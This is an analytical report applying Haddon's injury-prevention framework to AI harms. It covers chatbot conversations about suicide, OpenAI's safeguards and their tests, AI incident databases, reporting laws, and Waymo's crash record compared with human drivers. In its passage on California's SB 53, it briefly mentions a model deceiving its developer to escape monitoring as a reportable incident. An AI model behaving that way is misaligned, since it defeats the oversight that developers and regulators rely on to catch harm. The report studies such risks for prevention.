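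The nudification ban resembles Haddon's example of refusing to make plutonium, although it removes a product rather than the underlying ability. Image generators have existed since about 2017, but Hoffmann finds that incidents surged once dedicated apps and pornographic video generators became easy to get. A ban that makes such tools harder to find could reduce the harm even though the technology still exists. Its effect will depend partly on how far it covers general image generators that people misuse. Outsiders often cannot tell whether someone used a dedicated tool or misused a general one. In Hoffmann's random sample of 200 incidents of all kinds, 48 could have been either misuse or harm by design. The ban is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

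Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview shows that Haddon's strategies can work without the incremental method. The company acted on what the model could do in tests, without waiting for data on actual harm. A June 2026 review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. So the danger was probably real, though its size is uncertain. The restriction gave defenders only about two months before Anthropic put a similar model, with safeguards, on general release. Only a developer that still controls its model has this option, because nobody can recall a model once people can download it.

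Companies adopted all of these measures voluntarily, except the ban, and can withdraw most of them when they like. If the plaintiffs win, the California cases could put financial pressure on chatbot makers, as workers' compensation did on steel companies. But a long dispute over fault is closer to the older system, in which injured workers sued their employers.

### Self-harm and chatbot conversations

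Chatbot conversations about suicide are a useful test because they are frequent and OpenAI has published figures on them. In October 2025, it estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users that month, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, so this is about 1.2 million people a week. By September 2026, ChatGPT had more than a billion users, which would put the number above 1.5 million if the share stayed the same.

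The figure measures how often people in danger talk to ChatGPT, which is closer to exposure than to injury. Many of these people would have had suicidal thoughts anyway, and some may have found the conversation helpful.

The figure is also uncertain because such conversations are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 500 in every million, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. In a million messages, it would find 450 real cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than a third of its flags would be correct. Small changes in the detector can therefore change the estimate a lot. The false alarms also make it difficult to alert parents quickly without alarming many of them needlessly.

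In a Haddon matrix, the event could be a conversation in which a user starts to talk about suicide. The user is the host, and the chatbot is the vehicle. The agent is a reply that makes things worse, or the failure to direct the user to help.

| Phase | Human: the user | Vehicle: the chatbot | Environment: family, company, health services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | Remind users that they are talking to an AI tool; invite adults to name a trusted contact | Train the model to recognise distress; turn on teen protections by default | Parents link accounts and set quiet hours |
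| During the conversation | Encourage the user to take a break | Refuse harmful requests; suggest a crisis line; switch to a safer model | Reviewers alert a parent or trusted contact |
| After the conversation | Help the user to start and continue treatment | Take earlier warning signs into account in later conversations | Provide care; investigate what went wrong; compensate families |

OpenAI has introduced some version of nearly everything in the first two rows. The third row consists mostly of things that someone could do.

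The environment column is weaker for AI than for industrial machines because the people nearby may not see the danger. A colleague can see that a machine has caught a worker's hand, but a family may not know that a conversation is taking place. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot before her death. She did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend, so nobody outside the conversation had the information that would have prompted them to act. Her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, but they attributed this to her job search.

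#### Active measures

Reminders, parental settings and Trusted Contact all depend on somebody acting, and Trusted Contact depends on several people acting in turn. The user must first choose a contact. If an automated system later flags a conversation, trained staff review it. heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* reports that OpenAI aims to finish this review in less than an hour. If the staff see an acute risk, the contact receives a general warning with none of the chat's content and must then reach the user. The user can remove the contact at any time, and someone determined to tell nobody might never choose one.

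Human review may also be hard to expand. OpenAI's estimate of 1.2 million people a week comes to about 7,000 an hour, although only those who had enrolled would need this review. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at the company that could not keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

Similarly, parental alerts protect a teenager only if the parent has linked the accounts, the system detects the danger and the alert arrives in time. If half of families linked their accounts, the system detected three-quarters of dangerous conversations and half of the alerts arrived in time, parents would get a useful warning about fewer than one in five dangerous conversations. The real figures are unknown. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists the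 number of linked accounts, the delay before alerts arrive and the rate of missed alerts among the open questions.

#### Passive measures

Changes to the model's behaviour protect users without requiring them to do anything. They also spread far faster than safer cars do. A company that runs its own chatbot can change the default model for all its users almost at once, so a bad change would spread just as quickly.

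Teen protections are passive too, since OpenAI applies them by default to users under 18. But they depend on ChatGPT identifying those users, which it does by estimating age from signs such as the topics and times of conversations. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. In practice, teenagers may have to register with their true age to get the protections.

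#### Has anything reduced the harm?

OpenAI has evaluated its passive measures most thoroughly. It estimates that its October 2025 update cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies in conversations about self-harm and suicide by 65% in real use. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, the new model met the company's standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared its answers with those of an older model, GPT-4o, found 52% fewer undesirable ones. However, clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of ratings, so what counts as a good reply is partly a matter of opinion. OpenAI also chose the test conversations to be hard, so the failure rate in ordinary use would differ from the 9% in the test. ABC7 News took that 9% to be how often ChatGPT fails to refer people to help.

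An outside test in 2026 was less encouraging. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, ran the same prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, more than 4,000 in total. Some protections held up, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, but others failed or got worse. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought necessary.

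Parental alerts did badly as well. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) reports that testers posing as teenagers talked about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for up to an hour without triggering an alert. Only accounts with weeks of such conversations triggered any. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, and that most of the testing may have ended before then. Common Sense Media answered that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026).

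The institute's design is reasonable and resembles NHTSA's comparisons of the same car model before and after a change. However, OpenAI may have altered other things between the two rounds, and testers playing a role may not write like teenagers in trouble. NHTSA also compared deaths, whereas the institute scored replies, which is more like a crash test with dummies. Crash tests are useful because researchers have checked them against real injuries. In these studies, nobody has checked the scores for chatbot replies against real harm.

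The newest figures on active measures lack a comparison group. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that teenagers took a break or left within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared. Many might have done so without the reminder. OpenAI could find out by withholding it from a random share of long conversations, much as the seat belt researchers kept their messages off one television cable.

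None of these studies measured self-harm itself, so none shows that an intervention reduced it. Research on other ways to prevent suicide, such as restricting access to dangerous means, counts deaths. Doing the same for chatbots would be difficult. By the rule of thumb used for car safety devices, if an intervention prevented one death in ten, researchers would need about 760 deaths in the comparison group to distinguish its effect from chance. They would also need to know which of the people who died had used a chatbot and what it had told them.

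### Harm from the whole setting

Some safety engineers would object to looking for an agent at all. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies to AI the ideas of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studied accidents in complex software-controlled systems. Leveson argued that safety is a property of the whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators. A system can be dangerous even when every component works as intended. On this view, a planner who treats the chatbot's reply as the agent defines the problem too narrowly.

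In one of Hoffmann's cases, a program called NarxCare scores patients on their risk of misusing opioids. Its maker tells doctors to use the score as one piece of information among others. But many American states require doctors to consult the program before prescribing certain drugs, and in some states the police can see its data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licences therefore follow the score closely, and some patients with severe pain go without medicine they need. The harm comes from the combination of the score, the legal requirement and the police access, each of which may look defensible on its own.

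Haddon's approach can accommodate much of this. His matrix has a column for the environment, which would include both the law and the police. Leveson's view that an operator's mistakes are a product of the operator's surroundings is close to what Baker and Haddon wrote about the driver at the blocked intersection. Dobbe's example is a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck. Tesla stressed that drivers must stay attentive, but federal investigators found that the car's design had let the driver stop paying attention for long periods.

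The objection is more successful against the way people use the matrix. They fill in its cells one at a time, and the table doesn't show how a measure in one cell affects another. A chatbot company may train its model to discourage dependence in distressed users while the rest of its business encourages it. The technology newsletter Platformer describes research in which people gave higher ratings to chatbots that endorsed their behaviour. They also trusted these chatbots more and were more willing to ask them for advice again. Platformer expects companies to keep making products that users feel unable to live without, even as they try to protect a vulnerable minority. A matrix entry reading "train the model to recognise distress" would be correct, but it would not change the company's incentive to encourage dependence.

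Dobbe also doubts that statistics alone can make such systems safe, because their parts interact too much to behave like independent random events. This is a bigger problem for the incremental method than for Haddon's list of strategies, which does not depend on averages.

Leveson instead asks what anyone who controls a process needs to keep it safe. Dobbe lists four requirements: a goal that includes limits on what may happen, the power to act, a way to observe the state of the process, and an accurate idea of how it works. OpenAI has written down how its model should treat people in danger, and it can change the model, suggest a crisis line or send an alert. It is much less able to observe the process. It can read the conversation, but after the user closes the app it usually cannot tell whether that person called for help, went to sleep or came to harm. Without that information, the company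 can train the model to give better replies but cannot check whether they reduce injuries.

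## Can AI harms be counted well enough to guide prevention?

Hospitals, coroners and families may know what happened to a chatbot user when the company does not. Surveillance combines what such people know into one record. To guide prevention, the record needs four things:

- a case definition, so that everyone counts the same events
- reasonably complete reporting, or at least gaps that stay about the same size from year to year
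- a measure of exposure, such as miles driven
- a severity scale, so that a bruise does not count the same as a death.

### The emergency-room model

The American system for tracking product injuries shows how simple data collection can be. According to Baker and Haddon, staff at the 119 emergency rooms filled in a brief form and placed it in an electronic device. A central agency in Washington collected the data over telephone lines the same night. Because the hospitals were a representative sample, a few reports could produce a national estimate. If each hospital represented 40 nationwide, three crib injuries at one hospital would count as 120 in the national estimate.

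Officials based both design changes and safety standards on the results. Each form recorded the product involved, so officials could link a cluster of injuries to one kind of crib or stove, which a manufacturer could redesign. Later counts could show whether the new design had helped. Standards of the period were quite specific, and those for children's nightclothes covered how easily the cloth caught fire, how it burned and how much heat it held.

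The system covered only injuries involving products, and emergency room records don't show how many lawnmowers are in use, so officials had to get exposure data from elsewhere. But the system was sound enough that the government later extended it. *EDs treated 31 million injuries in 2000* reports a national estimate for nonfatal injuries of all kinds, based on the same system.

The system's main strength was that people hurt by a lawnmower went to hospital whether or not a newspaper reported the injury. People harmed by AI have no equivalent place to go.

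### AI incident databases

The public record of AI harm comes mostly from the news. The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, collects documented cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Anyone can submit a case, and human editors decide whether AI was involved enough to include it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. There were fewer than 100 a year until 2022.

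The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a second monitor that searches the news automatically in several languages. It found 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months, nearly as many as the first database recorded in a year. Both counts are rising, but they differ tenfold, so neither is close to complete. In a survey of businesses in the same report, the share of organisations reporting any AI incident stayed at 8% in 2024 and 2025, though the affected ones reported more incidents each.

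Relying on the news distorts the record in several ways. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that the databases miss unreported cases and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI, identifies two opposing biases. Public interest in AI leads to more reports, but as AI becomes routine, each failure becomes less newsworthy. The paper suggests that the second effect is probably much larger.

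The databases also lack a consistent unit. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicide, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 described individual cases, three reported safety tests, and three were general accounts, one of them based on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Together, the 12 entries might cover between 10,000 and 110,000 instances. The increase from 2024 to 2025 is therefore threefold if only individual cases are counted, sixfold if all entries are counted, and several thousandfold or more if every possible instance is counted.

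To avoid this, Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing the question before anyone looks at the data. Their template is an ordinary case definition that includes the exposure: among a certain group exposed in a certain way, how many suffer a certain harm in a certain period?

### How a rising count can hide a falling rate

Three quantities determine the number of incidents in a database:

recorded incidents = harm rate × exposure × share of incidents recorded

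The count for 2025 was 1.55 times the count for 2024, but we can't infer the harm rate from this alone. In the invented figures below, people used AI for 1,000 million hours in 2024 and the database recorded one in ten incidents. All three scenarios for 2025 produce 362 recorded incidents.

| | Hours of use (millions) | Share recorded | True incidents | Incidents per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
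| 2024 | 1,000 | 10% | 2,330 | 2.33 |
| 2025, falling rate | 2,000 | 10% | 3,620 | 1.81 |
| 2025, steady rate | 1,554 | 10% | 3,620 | 2.33 |
| 2025, growing rate | 2,000 | 5% | 7,240 | 3.62 |

Use doubled in both the second and last rows. In the second row, incidents per hour of use fell by 22%. In the last row, they rose by 55%, but journalists stopped covering half of the incidents they would once have covered. Nobody can tell which row is closest to the truth without measuring how much people use AI and what share of incidents is recorded.

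Mengesha and colleagues tried to make this correction for chatbots and self-harm in the United States. They estimated that conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Conversations with a bad reply rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the rate fell from 60% to 33%. Allowing for errors in their inputs, they estimated a 59% chance that the rate fell while exposure grew and a 10% chance that the rate rose, with the remaining 31% too close to call.

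The researchers estimated the number of bad replies by multiplying the number of conversations by OpenAI's own failure rates, so the falling rate reflects OpenAI's test results and is not independent evidence. Those tests used deliberately difficult conversations, which probably makes the totals too high. The researchers also assumed that other companies' chatbots fail as often as ChatGPT. The method shows how to separate harm from exposure, but it cannot confirm that chatbots became safer.

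### Testing the database against crash reports

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, asked whether news-based data could at least reveal the general state of a problem. Health agencies faced a similar difficulty during the COVID-19 pandemic, when case counts were unreliable but governments still had to act. They classified the epidemic into broad phases and matched their measures to each one. The study proposes six phases for a type of AI incident:

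1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded a case, which may only mean that nobody has looked.
2. Rare occurrence: cases appear now and then, at a very low rate.
3. Rapid expansion and unmitigated: cases grow faster than use of the technology, without effective controls.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: the rate settles at a persistently high level.
5. Endemic and mitigated: cases continue, but safeguards have made them less frequent and less severe.
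6. Rare and mitigated: cases are few and mild because the controls work.

Each phase suggests a different response. A regulator might only watch a rare problem but investigate a rapidly expanding one at once.

Driverless cars made it possible to check the method. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year, with penalties for not reporting. These figures don't depend on whether journalists cover a crash.

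The database contained 75 driverless-car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, with no more than four in any month. The state recorded as many as 22 collisions in a month. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Allowing for news that arrives two months late raised the correlation only to 0.20, which could easily be due to chance.

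Abraham and colleagues then used the same rules to assign a phase to each month, once from the database and once from the state's reports. The two agreed in 15.3% of months. To judge such a figure, statisticians ask how much agreement chance alone would produce. Two doctors who each call 90% of X-rays healthy will agree on 82% of them even if both decide by lottery. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

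kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here chance agreement was 9.7%, so kappa was 0.056 ÷ 0.903, or 0.062. In other words, the phases matched in 13 months when luck would have produced about eight. (The study counts 85 overlapping months, although the dates it gives span only 74.)

Much of the disagreement comes from months in which the database had no driverless-car incident. These made up 54% of the months compared, and the rules assigned them the phase "no evidenced occurrence", which the state's data never produced. Publicity also distorted the database's counts. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions dropped to almost nothing in the state's records, but the database showed an increase because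 the story attracted so much coverage.

The test is slightly unfair to the database, since California counts any collision while newspapers choose the unusual ones. The state's phases are also an imperfect standard, because the researchers had mileage only from December 2020 to November 2024 and classified raw counts rather than rates for other years. Still, a regulator relying on the database would have misjudged even the direction of change at an important moment.

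Severity was also hard to measure. The only available ratings reflected an incident's importance for national security, and none of the 75 incidents received the top rating, although people had died in some of them. The three highest-rated incidents were the pedestrian dragging, a navigation app's directions during a wildfire, and allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its software.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide the phase, using the statistics as an aid. To demonstrate this, they read the database entries themselves and picked out Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023 as the turning points. The conclusion is plausible but weakly supported, because they did not test it with an independent panel that had never seen the state's data.

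### Deepfakes

The study's second case was deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. There was no official record to check against. The researchers analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. As a substitute for exposure, they used the number of programmers who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake tools on the software site GitHub, and they adjusted for publicity using Google searches.

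The adjusted figure jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and stayed 0.43 standard deviations above its average for the remaining 43 months. The jump still appeared when the model's settings were changed, so it is probably a real feature of the data. Its meaning is less certain, because bookmarks measure interest among programmers rather than the number of fakes in circulation. The study's six-phase rules classified the present phase as "endemic and mitigated", but the researchers changed this to "endemic and unmitigated" because no intervention had been shown to reduce the problem at a structural level.

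They also compared the figures before and after various policies. The figures fell substantially after a TikTok policy of August 2020, but did not improve after international declarations and laws from 2022 to 2024. A platform can remove videos, but even a perfect count of deepfakes would not make it possible to recall software that people have already downloaded.

### Laws that require reports

California's crash reports were more useful than the news because the law required them. Several newer laws require reports about AI more generally. The table draws on Mengesha and colleagues' survey of these reporting requirements and on the text of California's law, SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

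| Rule | What it covers | What it leaves out | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents, reported to national authorities | Systems outside the high-risk categories; many harms outside the definition of "serious" | Postponed |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, reported by the developer to the EU AI Office | Companies that use the model in their own products; less powerful models | In force |
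| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Most harm to individuals; smaller models | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar incidents at a handful of leading developers | Much the same as SB 53 | Starts in 2027 |
| Adverse event reporting | Severe harms by law, lesser ones voluntarily | Depends on the final design | Proposal only |

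A recent amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) explains that companies signing the voluntary code for general-purpose models must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and describe the chain of events and the root cause. News-based databases seldom have this information because, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, they contain only what someone has published or volunteered.

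SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm: a death or injury caused by tampering with or theft of a model's internal parameters, a death or injury caused by a developer losing control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that makes catastrophe more likely, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. A suicide after months of chatbot conversations would normally fall outside all four categories, as would a fake nude photograph or a wrongful cut in benefits.

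Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The public can also report through a confidential portal, described on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of Cal OES, the state's emergency services office. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary without names.

None of these duties includes a measure of exposure. The reports describe an incident and its causes but not how many conversations or decisions went well, so even complete reporting would supply only the numerator of the harm rate. California's rules for driverless cars are better designed for prevention because they require companies to report both collisions and miles driven.

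The proposal closest to public health practice is modelled on the reporting of drug side effects. When a patient falls ill after taking a drug, the doctor, the patient or the manufacturer can notify the regulator without proving that the drug caused the illness. In 2025 Gailmard, Spence and colleagues proposed a similar system for AI in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, with compulsory reporting for a narrow class of severe events and voluntary reporting for everything else. Such a system would be good at revealing unexpected harms but worse at measuring trends, since voluntary reports also rise and fall with publicity.

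Nearly complete reporting is possible in some fields. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that American authorities receive reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. But harm from a chatbot is harder to recognise than a bird strike, and companies have more reason than pilots to hide it, because their reports could be used against them in court.

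### Confidentiality, cost and diffuse harms

Companies object that reports could reveal trade secrets or show attackers where a system is weak. SB 53 addresses this by exempting the reports from California's public records law, but the exemption also prevents outside researchers from checking or reusing the data. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If so, the government may still learn about many incidents from the press instead of from company reports.

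Wei and Heim suggest using separate channels to learn from mistakes and to hold companies to account, because one system rarely does both well. People report mistakes more freely when they don't fear a fine, so a confidential channel works best for learning. American aviation has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, alongside its regulators' other powers.

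The objection about cost applies to governments as well as companies. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, and a broad duty to report could overwhelm such an agency with poor-quality reports. Gailmard and colleagues answer that the compulsory tier should start small. This would keep the workload manageable but exclude the frequent, minor harms that the incremental method handles best. Sampling would work better for those harms. The emergency-room system uses a sample of injuries rather than a full count, and regulators could likewise ask a representative set of hospitals, schools or benefits offices about AI harms, or require companies to review a random sample of conversations.

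Some harms produce no incident to report. Mengesha and colleagues accept that incident reports are unsuitable for measuring harms that are very common, such as fake nude images, or very private, such as conversations about self-harm. They recommend population surveys and platform data instead. Surveys already measure some kinds of exposure. In December 2025, 32% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information, twice the share a year earlier.

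Deliberate harm is harder to count, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and most failed attempts go unreported. When Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not tell whether either was getting better or worse. Surveys also miss harms that victims don't know about. If a biased algorithm ranks a job applicant too low, the applicant sees only a rejection, so an auditor would have to compare the algorithm's decisions across thousands of applicants to find the harm.

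## What do driverless cars show?

Driverless cars are the AI application closest to Haddon's field, and researchers can compare them with human drivers on the same streets. American operators must report their crashes to NHTSA, so the counts don't depend on news reports. Most of the evidence is about Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, because other operators publish little or nothing about their mileage.

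### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo estimates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures work out to about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 for human drivers.

Waymo's researchers built the human figure, or benchmark, in four steps:

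1. They took police crash records and official estimates of miles driven for the areas where Waymo operates.
2. They kept only passenger vehicles and left out freeways.
3. They raised the number of injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them never reach the police.
4. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most.

The last step matters because crash rates differ a lot within a city. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If driverless taxis do three-fifths of their driving downtown, the fair comparison is with a human rate of 4.4.

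The 82% reduction is based on 183 crashes, so allowing for chance, the true figure could be between about 79% and 85%. Waymo estimates a 95% reduction in crashes that seriously injure or kill someone. That estimate is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58, so its range is wider, from about 85% to 99%. Neither range accounts for error in the benchmark, which is probably a larger problem than chance. Without the correction for unreported crashes, for example, the 82% would fall to about 74%.

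Waymo's own staff did this analysis, but they published the method in scientific journals and anyone can download the data. IIHS, the institute that Haddon once ran, has made an independent comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 reports that several companies filed between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed duplicates and trivial events, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Then they read the remaining 736 accounts and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

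Waymo's crash rate on this measure was 68% lower than the human rate, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%. The two analyses compare as follows for injury crashes alone.

| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Waymo crashes included | Any in which someone alleges an injury | Those a reasonable person might report to the police |
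| Adjustments to the human rate | For unreported crashes and for where Waymo drives | Neither |
| Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |

The reductions match even though the underlying rates differ by a factor of about two and a half. The gap is widest in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo's benchmark describes the busy streets where its cars mostly drive, while the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area. Even if Waymo's higher rate for its own cars, 0.67, is compared with the lower human rate, 1.49, its cars' rate is 55% lower. That comparison is biased against Waymo because its count includes minor injuries that few people would report.

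Other differences between the cars could explain part of the advantage. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag inflates also fell by 82%, and its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car. Waymo's cars are also newer than most, but a study of insurance claims done with the reinsurer Swiss Re compared them only with recent models and found 90% fewer claims for bodily injury across 25 million miles.

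The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Comparing Waymo with that average shows what happens when its cars replace typical driving, but a sober, attentive driver would be a higher standard. Teoh and colleagues add that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a driverless service safe. They also warn that their results apply only to Waymo, and that researchers cannot keep reading every crash report by hand as fleets grow.

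### The crashes that remain

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The article relies on Waymo's own accounts of the crashes, but the company's crash statistics fit the same pattern. Compared with human drivers, Waymos had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes.

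When Waymo's cars contributed to a crash, they had usually stopped in a bad place. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car onto a San Francisco freeway that it was not ready to use. It stopped in the right-hand lane, and an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck. The truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

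That crash does not count towards the 82%. Waymo includes only crashes in which something touches its car, because police records do not list vehicles that nobody hit, and it limits the comparison to surface streets. Both rules make the comparison with human drivers more consistent, but they leave out some of the harm that a badly stopped car can cause.

### Deaths and the rule of three

Deaths are so rare that even a dangerous fleet could drive a long way without one. Statisticians have a simple rule for what a clean record can prove. Let *p* be the chance of a fatal crash in any one mile, and assume that the miles are independent. The chance of driving *n* miles without a fatal crash is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

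(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. When *p* is tiny, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, a car that crosses a junction 100 times without a crash could still have a crash risk as high as 3% per crossing.

In 2016, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, used this reasoning to work out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Human drivers then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/*n* equal to that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed more than twelve years to cover that distance.

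Waymo's mileage has almost reached RAND's figure, but at least two fatal crashes have involved its driverless cars. In January 2025, a car travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a 27-year-old man died, according to the website Humanoid Liability. Understanding AI reports that in September 2025, a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the Waymo was pulling into a parking lot. The crash threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider died in hospital.

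Both crashes count, even though Waymo may not have been at fault in either, because the human death rate includes deaths regardless of who was to blame. There may have been a third fatal crash by June 2026. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, but the company does not report deaths separately.

With two fatal crashes, the 3 in the rule becomes about 6.3, so Waymo's true rate could be as high as 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, roughly twice the national death rate. The fleet would need to reach about 580 million miles in total without another fatal crash to bring that upper limit down to RAND's benchmark.

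The national rate is not the best comparison because it includes rural roads and freeways. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles on non-freeway roads in the areas where Waymo operated. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, counting each vehicle involved. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage. With six expected, two or fewer would occur by chance about 6% of the time, and three or fewer about 15% of the time. Waymo's cars are therefore probably less deadly than human drivers on similar roads, but they have not driven far enough to be sure. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles for a separate comparison of deaths.

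Serious injuries can stand in for deaths because they are more common, but there is a reason not to assume that deaths have also fallen by 95%. Among human drivers, roughly one in ten of these severe crashes is fatal. If both known deaths are among Waymo's three severe crashes, its share is two in three. With so few crashes, the difference could easily be due to chance.

All of these calculations also assume that the fleet's software never changes, but Waymo pools its miles across every version. Quartz (2026) put the total at over 220 million miles through March, so the fleet added roughly 17 million a month that spring. At that pace, one version would have to stay in use for about 16 months to cover 275 million miles. Waymo updates its software much more often, so mileage alone cannot show that the current version rarely causes deaths.

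### Faults that reach every car

A new software version can introduce a defect into every car at once. In September 2025, Waymo widely deployed a release that changed how its cars predict the behaviour of other road users. As a side effect, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 3,067 affected cars, all with the defect. Police issued 12 citations, but no car hit anyone.

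Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and Waymo's safety board considered how often they do so before deciding on a recall. But one person's bad habit does not spread to thousands of other drivers within weeks. The 100% figure is normal for Waymo and also appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covered 444 cars. By November 2026, a fault in the shared software could affect ten times as many.

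Events outside the car can also affect the whole fleet. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stalled at junctions and blocked traffic. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo later said that so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind.

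Staffing for an average day doesn't help much when many cars need help at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs two minutes of help every ten hours. Four people can handle that. If a power cut makes each car need the same help every ten minutes, the company needs 200 people.

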